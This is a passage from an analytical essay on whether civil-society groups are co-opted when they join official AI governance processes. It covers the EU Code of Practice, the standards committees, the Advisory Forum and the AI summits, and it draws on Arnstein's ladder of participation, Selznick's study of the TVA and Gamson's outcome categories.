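# Co-optation risk when civil society joins official AI governance processes

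## What seats is civil society offered in AI governance, and what would co-optation be?

Governments and AI companies regularly invite civil society groups to join the summits, drafting processes, standards committees and advisory boards where they make rules for AI. These groups are mostly rights organisations, trade unions, consumer bodies and non-profits that work on AI safety. Joining gives them a chance to change decisions from inside. It also helps the host, because a rule tends to look more acceptable when its critics helped make it. Co-optation occurs when a process absorbs its critics and carries on much as before.

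In early 2025, the European Union was drafting its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary rulebook that helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous civil-society participant in the drafting: "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it." The same person feared that the minimum requirements would drop if groups like theirs left. Reporters Without Borders left, while others stayed because of that fear.

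### Who counts as civil society

Civil society means organised groups outside government and business. Independent academics often sit beside them, but as individuals, so it helps to name them separately. Definitions vary considerably, and any count of civil-society seats depends on the definition used. *AI Governance* (2025), from the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, includes academics and whistleblowers. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists an association of small businesses among the civil-society bodies at a standards meeting.

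The groups also want different things. During the Code talks, the European Writers Council wanted a title-by-title list of the works that companies had used to train their models. Article 19, a free-expression organisation, complained that one draft let companies treat risks to fundamental rights as optional. The same draft kept nuclear risks and loss of human oversight on the mandatory list, where an AI safety non-profit would most want them.

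Civil-society groups openly disagree about which AI risks should take priority. Renaissance Numérique describes "longtermism", the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's priorities, as a threat to the representation of the public interest. It argues that attention to prospective risks lessens responsibility for present discrimination and monopoly, and it counts 21 organisations as longtermist. Safety groups would be unlikely to accept that description, since a catastrophe would harm the public too. This disagreement matters for judging co-optation because civil society has no single position for a host to adopt or ignore, and whether a concession is big enough depends on whose demand it is measured against.

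Most groups never face the dilemma because they don't work on AI rules. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society organisations, surveyed its members for *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a report whose references run to May 2026. It received 293 responses, and 17 percent of respondents, or roughly 50 organisations, try to influence how AI is developed, deployed or regulated. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such advocacy. The respondents belong to one network and chose to answer, so the 17 percent figure can't represent civil society worldwide. If groups with an interest in AI were more likely to reply, the true share is even lower.

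Lack of money and expertise are the main obstacles to taking part within the organisations themselves, and groups from poorer countries also face travel costs, visa requirements and the dominance of English. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that, in Verma's experience in India, funders pay generously for work alongside an AI provider or on a government regulation, but stop paying when someone argues that policing or welfare may not need AI. This is one person's account. If it holds more widely, funders narrow the field before any invitations go out, and the groups that can afford to take part are already the ones most comfortable with the host's assumptions.

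### Six kinds of seat

Civil society seats come with very different formal rights, which the word "participation" obscures. Seats are easiest to sort by what the holder can do.

The most limited role civil society is offered is attendance. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes this role at the AI summits, a series of government-hosted meetings that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where civil-society speakers appear on panels while others set the agenda. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the organisers excluded civil society on the day the Prime Minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

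In the Code process, civil-society groups took part mainly by sending written comments on drafts that independent experts wrote. Consultations of this kind are common and require little of the host. Renaissance Numérique notes that participants rarely hear how their input was used.

Civil society has a drafting seat in the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act. These standards matter because a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The committee belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, which give automatic entry to designated bodies for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), these bodies sit as observers in the committee and as experts in its working groups, where they have the same rights as every other expert.

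Civil society has equal rights on the committee but far fewer members than business. Euronews (2025) reported a count by Corporate Europe Observatory in which companies and consultancies supplied 55 percent of the committee's 143 members and civil society 9 percent. The European Commission (2025) answered that rights organisations take part in AI standards far more than in those for other product-safety laws, which can be true even if their share is small. ETUC has 3.6 full-time posts to oversee all its standards work, from face masks to AI, and calls the system "pay to play".

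Experts with a drafting seat can also be limited to commenting. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) sped up the AI standards by handing the texts to a new drafting group. The working groups, whose experts used to draft those texts, now receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, advises the Commission and the AI Board (the member states' representatives). It may prepare opinions when either asks, and the Commission must consult it when preparing requests for standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a legal non-profit that holds a seat on the Forum, counts 36 representatives of non-profits among the 174 members in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*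 (2026). The Commission does not have to follow the Forum's advice, which is normal. Kaminski and Malgieri, two legal scholars whom Renaissance Numérique quotes, knew of no law anywhere that requires companies or agencies to adopt stakeholders' recommendations.

Voting is much rarer. Renaissance Numérique reports that NGOs vote directly in some standards work, but names no AI case. In the European committee, the votes belong to 34 national standards bodies. A union that wanted to sway the result would need people in each, and ETUC says it doesn't have them. The AI safety non-profit SaferAI attends as part of a national delegation. The consumer, worker and environmental bodies have a special right to publish an "Opinion" on a draft while the ballot is open, but it does not affect the outcome of the vote. ETUC called the right "nice to have" with "limited teeth".

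None of the bodies above gives civil society a veto, the power to stop a decision outright, and no other official AI process appears to either. The closest thing is a plan in a research project. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a crisis-reporting system in Malawi. The system's designers at New York University and their local partners want community councils to oversee data practices, model updates and deployment. The essay calls such projects early-stage experiments.

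### Arnstein's ladder

The standard way of ranking such seats comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which sets out eight rungs according to how much power citizens have over the result. Sherry Arnstein studied American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, above all Model Cities, a federal scheme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods.

1. Manipulation. Officials put people on "rubberstamp" committees to educate them or to engineer their support. In Arnstein's example, residents sign a proposal for a neighbourhood centre and discover after the ribbon-cutting that it only refers them to the same old agencies across town.
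2. Therapy. Officials treat the participants as the thing that needs fixing. A father whose baby died after a hospital sent them home complained to a local board, and the board invited him to child-care sessions.
3. Informing. Information flows one way, often late and in jargon.
4. Consultation. Officials ask for opinions through surveys and hearings and give no assurance that the answers will count.
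5. Placation. A few citizens get seats on a board, or a committee advises without end, while officials keep the right to judge the advice.
6. Partnership. Citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions, under ground rules that neither side can change alone. In Philadelphia a residents' organisation won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, a budget for its own staff, and the right to hold back any plan until the city had settled differences with it.
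7. Delegated power. Citizens hold a majority of seats or a veto. Residents of one New Haven neighbourhood had eleven of twenty-one seats and most of the planning money.
8. Citizen control. Residents run the programme. No Model City reached this rung, since city councils kept final approval.

In Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, the bottom two rungs are "nonparticipation", the next three are "tokenism" and the top three are citizen power. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared any significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to do so.

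The AI seats sit mostly in the middle.

| Seat | AI case | Rung | Why there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending | Summit panels | 3 to 4 | Guests speak, with no route from the panel to the outcome |
| Commenting | The Code | 4 | Groups give opinions, and the drafters choose among them |
| Advising | Advisory Forum | 5 | The law secures a place, and the Commission decides |
| Drafting | European AI standards | 5, near the top | Experts negotiate the text, and national bodies vote on it |
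| Voting | National delegations to the same committee | 6 at most | A group shares in one country's vote |
| Vetoing | None in an official process | 6 to 7 | The Malawi councils would come close if they work as planned |

The drafting seat is arguably one rung below partnership on Arnstein's ladder. Working-group experts do bargain over wording, but partnership also requires ground rules that the powerful side can't change alone, and the standards organisations changed the drafting route in October 2025 through their own technical board. The picture is similar in projects that invite communities to help design AI systems. *To be truly participative* cites a review of 80 such projects, the vast majority of which consulted people on narrow details of implementation.

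Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits. Neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, a more accurate ladder might have 150 rungs, and the same arrangement can appear on several rungs. For example, officials might hire poor residents for their skills, to placate them, or to co-opt them. Some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to muzzle them. A seat's rung therefore shows how much formal power it carries but not how holding it affects the person, and co-optation concerns that effect.

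### Telling exclusion, tokenism and co-optation apart

Exclusion means keeping a group out of a process, or out of the part of it where the decisions happen. An official participant can still be excluded. For example, the companies that build the models had workshops with the Code's chairs that civil society could not attend.

Tokenism here means giving a group a visible place with no real influence on the decision. Arnstein uses the term more broadly, for every seat without guaranteed power, so her usage includes advisory seats whose holders do change decisions. This definition excludes those seats. Another definition, reprinted by Renaissance Numérique, is based on the host's intentions, with the host wanting to be seen consulting but not intending to change anything. Both intentions and influence are hard to prove, but researchers can at least look for influence by comparing texts.

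Co-optation is absorbing critics into a process so that their opposition weakens or their presence lends it approval, without a matching change in the decision. The political scientists Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, use a stricter definition, in which the critics gain no new advantages and lose their credibility as independent actors. This definition misses cases where critics drop major objections in return for a small advantage.

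Suppose a city plans to use AI software to select tenants for eviction, and gives a seat on the project board to a tenants' union that opposes the whole scheme. If the board meets six times, the city changes nothing, and the union says so publicly and keeps up its picket, then the city has ignored the union but not co-opted it. The union is still campaigning, and nobody can claim its support. Now suppose the city instead agrees to have a human official sign each eviction notice. The union calls off the picket, and the city launches the software with the union's name in the press release. The union won a real concession, but it was co-opted because it gave up its entire campaign in return for a signature on a process it had wanted to stop. If the city had dropped the software in return for an end to the picket, that would have been an ordinary bargain.

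Anyone who calls a case co-optation therefore has to show three things: that opposition weakened or the group's presence lent approval, that the decision did not change correspondingly, and that taking part was the cause.

For the first, one can compare what a group said and did before and after it joined, or look at how the host uses its name. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invokes everyone who took part by presenting the Code as the product of "a multi-stakeholder process", but that phrase alone doesn't show whether any reader thought better of the Code as a result. Not every participant went quiet, since Article 19's representative criticised the drafts on the record while still taking part.

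The second claim depends on counterfactual influence, which is the difference between the actual decision and the one the host would have made without the group. Comparing an early draft with the final text is not enough to establish this, because a text can get weaker between drafts and still be stronger than it would have been without the group. The anonymous participant in the Code was hoping for that outcome.

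Cause is the hardest part to show. A campaign may fade because its grant ran out, and the CIVICUS answers suggest this is common. Its staff may also have spent months with the engineers and concluded, for good reasons, that their objection was mistaken. From outside, a group that changed its mind this way looks the same as one that went quiet to keep its seat.

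## How can a seat turn critics into supporters, and how can it give them power?

Co-optation became an established idea in social science in large part through *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal dam-building agency. The US Congress created the TVA in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. The agency was new to a region with strong local interests, and it promised to work through "grass roots" institutions. Selznick examined what that promise meant in practice.

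Selznick defined co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). He distinguished cases where the newcomers get power from cases where they don't.

In formal co-optation, an organisation gives people visible positions and lets them share the work and the blame. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) did this with local voluntary associations across the valley. In Selznick's words, their members shared "responsibility for power, rather than power itself". For example, the TVA could take the land of families living on the planned site of the Norris Dam even if a local committee objected.

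In informal co-optation, an organisation gives part of the decision to someone who can already harm it. It usually does so quietly, since an open handover would make it look weak. The TVA gave much of its farm programme to the region's state agricultural colleges, which were closely allied with the American Farm Bureau, a lobby for better-off farmers. The colleges then changed the TVA through sympathisers in its agricultural department, who pushed it to buy less land around its reservoirs for public use and to oppose other federal agencies that wanted to work with farmers in the valley. *Missing in Action* (2015), a reassessment of Selznick's work, treats this deflection of an organisation's goals by interest groups as one of his main concerns.

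The TVA is only one case, and *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of its early years, assigns a large role to conflicts within the New Deal and to "ruthless domination". Still, Selznick's distinction is a good reason to look beyond the list of committee members. The colleges got their way because the TVA couldn't run a farm programme against their opposition, whereas it needed only the voluntary associations' presence. An AI company that a government hopes to attract may have the same kind of power as the colleges did, even without a seat.

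### Being accepted and gaining something

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), another sociologist, William Gamson, tried to measure outcomes like these in a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged the powerful in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Combining the answers gives four outcomes, which Giugni (1994) lists in *The outcomes of social movements*, a review of the field.

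| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response | Co-optation |
| Not accepted | Preemption | Collapse |

*What Works?* (Fuller 2005) reports that 49 percent of the groups won most or all of the new advantages they sought. A seat is a form of acceptance, so it doesn't settle Gamson's second question, whether a group wins new advantages. Groups can also win advantages without a seat. In the 1930s the Townsend Movement demanded $200 a month for every American aged sixty or older. It never got that, but *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, credits it with influencing the Social Security Act of 1935. This outcome comes close to what Gamson called preemption.

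Gamson's definition of co-optation is broader than the one used here because it doesn't require anyone's opposition to weaken. His grid would count the tenants' union as co-opted even though it kept picketing after the city ignored it. Some seats are also arguably gains in themselves. The textbook chapter classes inclusion in decision-making as a structural gain, with the vote for women as its example. That classification suits a movement that demands representation, but it works badly for one that wants a ban on facial recognition and gets a seat on the facial recognition committee.

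Gamson found that groups did better when they had a single demand, a centralised and bureaucratic organisation, and no internal factions. Groups that tried to replace their opponents did worse. As Giugni points out, the analysis mostly treats acceptance and advantages separately and makes little use of the four combined outcomes, so we can't learn much from it about which groups are accepted but gain no advantages. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and concluded that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, which depended instead on whether a national crisis occurred. Other reanalyses largely supported Gamson. If Goldstone is right, a group considering a seat may find that the choice between inside and outside tactics matters less than when it makes that choice.

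### How a seat weakens critics

Several separate processes can lead from a seat to co-optation. They often run together, but each leaves its own trace.

The most familiar mechanism is lent reputation. People who trust a rights organisation but have no time to read a technical rulebook see its name among the participants and assume that someone competent checked the text. Critics who stayed outside then look unreasonable, and the host can get the text through with fewer concessions. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes an old version of this in British colonial rule in Africa, where administrators governed through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so this warning came partly from inside the industry. Birhane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for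 weak or predetermined exercises that organisers present as participation. The warning sign is a host that lists its participants instead of giving its reasons, especially when some of them objected to the result. Survey experiments could test whether audiences do give a process more credit because of who took part.

A host can also settle the main question before it invites anyone, leaving the guests to argue about details and improve a plan they might have rejected. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the child welfare agency has used software since 2016 to score families for the risk of maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. At community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. Some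 affected families had a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that recorded this objection as input. A group can check for a fixed agenda by comparing the date of its first invitation with the date of the decision it objects to, and by asking whether the host could accept "don't build it" as an answer.

A seat also takes up staff time. Each draft brings a deadline, and the people who know enough to comment are usually those who would brief journalists or prepare a lawsuit. If a group has five policy staff and assigns one to a drafting process for a year, it loses a fifth of its policy capacity for everything else. ETUC's small standards team has very little time to spare. The host faces less outside pressure without having asked anyone to stop. This shows up when a group's formal submissions rise while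 its reports, press work and court filings fall on an unchanged budget.

Confidentiality rules can silence even a group that has plenty of time. Members who learn about a weakness in a draft can't publish it, so their public criticism becomes vague and easy to dismiss. If they break the rule, they lose the seat. The rules are useful because officials and engineers speak more frankly in private. There is little evidence on how much the rules weaken criticism, because a group bound to secrecy can't easily document what it was kept from saying. But one can check whether a group's public statements became less specific after it joined.

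Long contact also changes people. Someone who attends every meeting learns the host's vocabulary and constraints, gets to know the staff, and may begin to drop demands as "unrealistic" before anyone has rejected them. Selznick saw the reverse at the TVA, whose own officials came to defend the colleges' interests, and there is no reason to think campaigners are immune. Some of this change is ordinary learning. One check is whether the representative can name the fact or argument that changed their mind, and whether colleagues who never attended find it convincing.

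Finally, a host can choose whom to bargain with, and it will tend to choose moderates. Fuller describes this as part of the "radical flank effect", in which radicals make the moderates in their movement more attractive as negotiating partners. That can help the whole cause. In the early 1960s, newer groups that organised sit-ins made the NAACP, an older civil rights organisation, look moderate by comparison. Contributions to it rose tenfold over the next several years, and its own goals became more radical. But moderates may instead settle for very little and defend the settlement against their former allies, so that the excluded groups have to oppose both the host and the moderates. Fuller names the harm done by such factionalism as one of the clearest findings in Gamson's data. A split has probably begun if an invited group shifts its public criticism from the host to the groups outside.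 Civil society is already divided over which AI risks to prioritise, so hosts can choose groups according to their side in that dispute.

Participants in AI projects often make something valuable that companies can exploit, a risk mostly missing from older accounts of committees. Birhane and colleagues discuss Masakhane, a community of more than 400 people who built translation benchmarks for 39 African languages. The community made its own decisions, but a company with more data and computing power could still use the results in products that do little for the speakers. The paper raises this as a possibility and reports no case of a company doing it. In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to share the data with companies and wrote rules to keep control of it. The risk of a company taking such work differs from co-optation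 in the main sense, because it doesn't require anyone's opposition to weaken.

### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena argue that consultation often changes nothing, even where officials mean well, because of how agencies document it. A public agency has to show that it consulted people, so it keeps records an auditor can check: meetings held, people present, and comments sorted by theme. It chooses these categories before anyone speaks. A request for clearer notices to families fits into a table of comments, but there is no category for "this system should not exist." They call this the legibility trap, borrowing from the political scientist James Scott, who used "legibility" for the way states simplify society in order to administer it.

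The trap, in their account, needs three conditions:

1. The agency can account only for what it has recorded.
2. It fixes the categories of the record before the consultation, for example in procurement documents or reporting templates.
3. The contributions that would restrict the agency most do not fit those categories. These include refusal, rejection of the system's premise, and testimony about harm that goes beyond the design of the software.

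When all three hold, a kinder facilitator or a better workshop won't help, and neither will more detailed logs, which filter out the same things "at a higher resolution". This argument differs from the usual complaint that participation lacks legal force, because a law that requires consultation also requires proof of it, and that proof reintroduces the categories.

To support this, the two researchers read 22 documents from three American cases. They noted who speaks in each document, what words describe the public's contribution, how officials justify decisions, where in the text the public appears, and what community sources include that official ones omit. In an FAQ about its child welfare tool, for instance, Allegheny County wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" and counted six project meetings, but did not report what anyone said at them. A separate evaluation listed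 the stakeholders as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose data the tool processes do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

The Detroit case is weaker evidence. The police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input, and in September 2020 the city council voted to extend it. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate justified a vote for the contract by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena see this as the moment when an institution turns a charge of racial injustice into one preference among others. But their source is a report by the radio station WDET, which can't show how the council itself recorded Petty's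 words. The exchange also fits a simpler explanation, that Tate understood the objection and disagreed with it.

Detroit later passed an ordinance that requires a hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. It exempts "exigent circumstances", which the police define, and moves the approval of these exceptions into closed session. After years of organising, Petty reported being "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena treat testifying repeatedly without getting an answer as a harm in itself, because it wears down people's ability to act politically. That is plausible, but one person's statement can't show how common this harm is or separate it from the ordinary fatigue of a long campaign.

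Oakland is their example of a partial escape from co-optation. By law, the city council cannot approve surveillance technology until it has considered the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Four features set Oakland apart: the power to refuse existed in law before any particular consultation, the oversight body is independent of the police, the agency bears the burden of proof, and a review takes place every year. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission requested.

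The paper offers an argument with some textual evidence behind it. The documents record what agencies wrote, which isn't enough to establish that different categories would have produced different decisions. The researchers chose the three cases to illustrate variations of the mechanism. They reconciled their readings by discussion and give no figure for how often they agreed. The theory may also be hard to disprove, since Oakland's success supports it and Oakland's failures count as the trap returning at a higher level. To their credit, Pandey and Saxena say they would be refuted by one case where good design of the consultation, without any outside legal authority, gave a community real accountability over a public AI system in use. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed.

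How far this applies to summits and international rule-making is uncertain. Comment forms there also have fixed headings, but the participants are often professional organisations that can publish a rejection themselves. In *Beyond the Façade*, an opinion essay written around the Paris AI summit, van Geuns (2025) similarly complains that organisers in these settings count the stakeholders they consulted and the forums they held, but do not measure what changed as a result. Van Geuns would instead ask whether any authority to decide moved from one party to another.

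### How a seat gives critics power

Early information is probably the most underrated benefit of a seat. A group that sees a plan before publication can find the clause that matters, warn its allies and object while the text is still easy to change. In Detroit, the police signed their contract without announcing it, so the coalition had to fight the renewal of a system already in use, which is much harder than stopping a purchase. Oakland's law puts the commission's review before the purchase. Early information is of little use, though, if the group has promised not to act on it.

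Drafters are often short of time and expertise, so someone who gives them a usable paragraph has a good chance of seeing it in the final text. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, argue that governments struggle to recruit AI specialists and depend on companies and consultants throughout policymaking. This dependence is a danger, but it also gives anyone else who can write a workable clause a chance to influence policy. In Oakland, a coalition of privacy groups wrote guidance under which accountability means "more than serving as a passive receptacle for feedback", and the city incorporated the document into its official privacy principles. Such influence is unusually easy to trace, because researchers can match the wording and check the dates. It is also easy to overrate, because a city can adopt good language on accountability and still withhold documents.

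A seat also brings a group into contact with officials who already want what it wants. Such an official may lack evidence, or may need to show a superior that people outside government care about the issue. The group supplies both, and the official then argues for the change in meetings the group can't attend. Fuller summarises research on organisations of homeless people, which found that the successful ones either used disruptive tactics and had allies on the city council, or used quieter tactics in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Where a group had both the allies and the agency, its tactics made no difference. But an ally can change jobs, and a group may soften its criticism to protect someone it relies on.

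Formal participation creates a record that can be useful years later. If a group asks for a document and the agency refuses, a court or a journalist can use the refusal. The Oakland lawsuit worked this way, relying on requests that the commission had a legal right to make. This slightly limits the legibility argument, because official categories that leave out a protest can still preserve evidence of a breach of duty. The record's usefulness depends heavily on who writes it. A group that files its objection in its own words and publishes a copy doesn't have to rely on the host's summary.

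The last source of power is a credible threat to leave. If the host wants a group's name on the result, the group can demand something in return. The threat fails if another organisation will take the group's place, if nobody would notice its departure, or if it has no other work to turn to. It is strongest for organisations whose power doesn't depend on the seat. Pandey and Saxena point to UTOPIA, a Scandinavian project in which workers helped design the technology they would use. Its participants had the backing of a legal agreement and a trade union, but later designers copied the workshops without the union.

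### When each effect should dominate

Selznick's distinction suggests that whether a seat gives a group power depends largely on what the host needs from the group. A host that needs only approval can get it from the group's attendance, so it has little reason to concede anything more. If it can't proceed without the group's consent, it has to bargain. Indian law provides an example outside AI. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) explains that when the government acquires land for a private company's project with a public purpose, 80 percent of affected families must first consent. Those families would have power even if they were silent and polite at every meeting.

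Most AI processes fall between these two, because the host wants both approval and knowledge. Knowledge gives a group some leverage, but less than it might expect, because companies can also supply technical advice and have more people to write it. A civil-society group should therefore have the most influence where it knows something companies don't know or won't share, such as how a welfare system treats the people who depend on it.

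Timing should matter almost as much. A seat is more valuable before the host signs a contract or announces a date, because after that any large change means admitting a mistake. If Goldstone is right about crises, a seat may also be nearly useless for years and then suddenly useful after a scandal, when officials need a proposal quickly. That would favour seats that take little work to hold over those that take up the time of the staff who would have to write the proposal.

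The other main condition is the group's independence from the host. Co-optation should be most likely where the host pays the group's costs, controls what it can publish and can replace it easily. A group with its own money, members and right to speak can use what it learns, and can carry on without the seat. It need not always keep up a noisy campaign. In the studies Fuller reviews, disruption helped when the target had ignored gentler methods, but could waste resources and alienate allies where officials were already sympathetic.

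## What have civil-society groups gained at the AI summits?

It is hard for civil society to win anything at the AI summits, because the host government decides who comes, only governments and international bodies sign the final declaration, and the declaration is not binding. A host may want campaign groups to attend, but it never needs their consent. There have been four summits, at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Geneva will host the next in 2027.

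### Bletchley Park

The UK government limited the summit to the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It worried mainly that people would misuse these models or lose control of them. It also kept the guest list short. Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who helped plan the summit, announced "around 100 attendees", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He gave the small venue and the need for focus as reasons. The only companies invited would be those building the most powerful models, so that they would face proper scrutiny. In the end about 150 people came.

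The UK government's list of confirmed attendees at the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 institutions under academia and civil society. Most are universities, academies and research institutes. About half a dozen work mainly on extreme risks, including the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center. Roughly as many work on rights and accountability, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The list includes no trade unions.

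Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts sent an open letter to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that the signatories complained the government had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. They wanted governments to deal with harms that people already suffer, such as being fired by an algorithm or profiled by a lender based on their postcode. They also wanted "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the people most exposed to those harms.

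Sunak had already defended the focus in a speech on 26 October. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he argued that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that governments should prepare because the consequences would be so serious. That is a reasonable case for the subject, since a two-day meeting that tries to cover everything may settle nothing. But it doesn't explain the guest list well, because a government that included 46 academic and civil-society institutions could also have included a union.

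The UK government defended itself by saying it had listened to a much wider group beforehand. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of pre-summit engagement reports 24 events, many of them with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and says that hundreds of people and organisations took part. Participants raised bias, disinformation and job losses. The summary says that none of these views reflects government policy and that nobody checked how widely participants shared them. It also says that the new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models, would look at social harms as well as extreme ones. That is some gain, but the government doesn't link it to any particular group's request.

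Some of the groups inside objected too. On the first day, twelve of the organisations and individuals attending signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They asked governments to enforce existing laws, make independent testing a legal requirement, and stop companies from marking "their own homework". They admitted they were "a limited few" who couldn't speak for everyone AI affects. The AI Now Institute signed the open letter, attended the summit it had criticised, and then signed this statement. Another signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks, so the two camps overlapped at least a little.

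The statement came too late to change the declaration, which the countries agreed on that same day. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. But its agenda for action covers only frontier risks and contains no promise of legislation. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) comes closer to the dissenters' position. It records that "multiple participants", whom it does not name, thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing.

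On the second day, governments and companies agreed that states would test new models. The dissenters had wanted something similar, but they can't take credit for the agreement, because Sunak had described the government's testing plans a week earlier. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists world leaders and ten companies as the parties. Civil-society representatives joined some of that day's discussions, according to the chair's summary, but were not parties.

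To groups worried about extreme risks, the same summit looked like a breakthrough. The whole agenda was about those risks, governments promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, and they commissioned an international scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who shares that worry. But stronger proposals, such as requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, only made it onto a list of ideas for later summits. It is also unclear how much these groups gained by attending. The government published the summit's objectives on 4 September, two months before the Bletchley meeting, so any influence the groups had over its subject came before they attended.

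### Seoul

The Seoul summit continued the Bletchley agenda, but there is much less evidence about civil society's part in it. Hickok and colleagues describe the arrangements for civil society at the other three summits but not at Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, civil-society groups and technical experts welcomed Seoul's emphasis on safety research and scientific cooperation, but worried about who dominated the field of AI safety. Companies made voluntary safety commitments. Reporters Without Borders later complained that the Seoul declaration did not mention "information integrity", the protection of reliable news and facts from manipulation. This evidence is not enough to show either that civil society gained anything at Seoul or that the hosts ignored it.

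### Paris

The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* calls the event "unprecedented in its inclusiveness" and describes a preparatory structure that Bletchley did not have. A steering committee brought together some 40 countries and international institutions, with members from universities, business and civil society. It met five times and gave general direction to five working groups, called contact groups, on work, culture, trust, public-interest AI and global governance. An envoy led each group, and the five together were responsible for "jointly building the Summit's outcomes".

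More than 700 people joined the working groups from summer 2024, and the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) later put the figure above 800. The group on trust included about 50 civil-society organisations, 30 companies and more than 20 states. The group on work included "social partners", the European term for unions and employers' associations, which gave unions a place they had lacked at Bletchley. France also held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended.

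The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports that a parallel public consultation gathered views from more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts. Participants asked for a report card on whether companies keep their promises, mandatory efficiency standards for AI systems, and better ways for civil society to take part in governance.

Critics objected mainly to the summit itself. Amnesty International (2025) called civil society's place on the main agenda "wholly inadequate" and said that the organisers had not helped activists who needed visas. Access Now, a digital-rights group that attended, regretted in *AI Action Summit* that only a few civil-society organisations were invited, especially from outside Europe and North America, and that technology companies had dominated the stage. ARTICLE 19 made a similar complaint in *AI Summit*.

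Governments negotiated the final statement among themselves, in a much more closed process than the working groups. *AI Action Summit*, by the Paraguayan digital-rights organisation TEDIC, reports criticism that they did so without first consulting civil society or academics. The French claim and the critics' claim can therefore both be true, because the working groups could help design projects for the summit to launch while diplomats kept control of the declaration.

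About 60 countries and international bodies signed the AI Action Summit statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, as Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported. The text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, covers much of what concerned the Bletchley dissenters. It mentions human rights, market concentration, workers, energy use and information integrity, but imposes no duties on companies.

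This time the safety groups were unhappy. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Euronews that the declaration consisted of "appeasing words that lack substance" and ignored security threats. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments from those summits, but safety, which had filled an entire summit fifteen months earlier, took up only part of a paragraph. The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host picks the theme, and a group that gets its subject onto one agenda may have to do so again at the next summit.

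### Can anyone find civil society's fingerprints on the Paris text?

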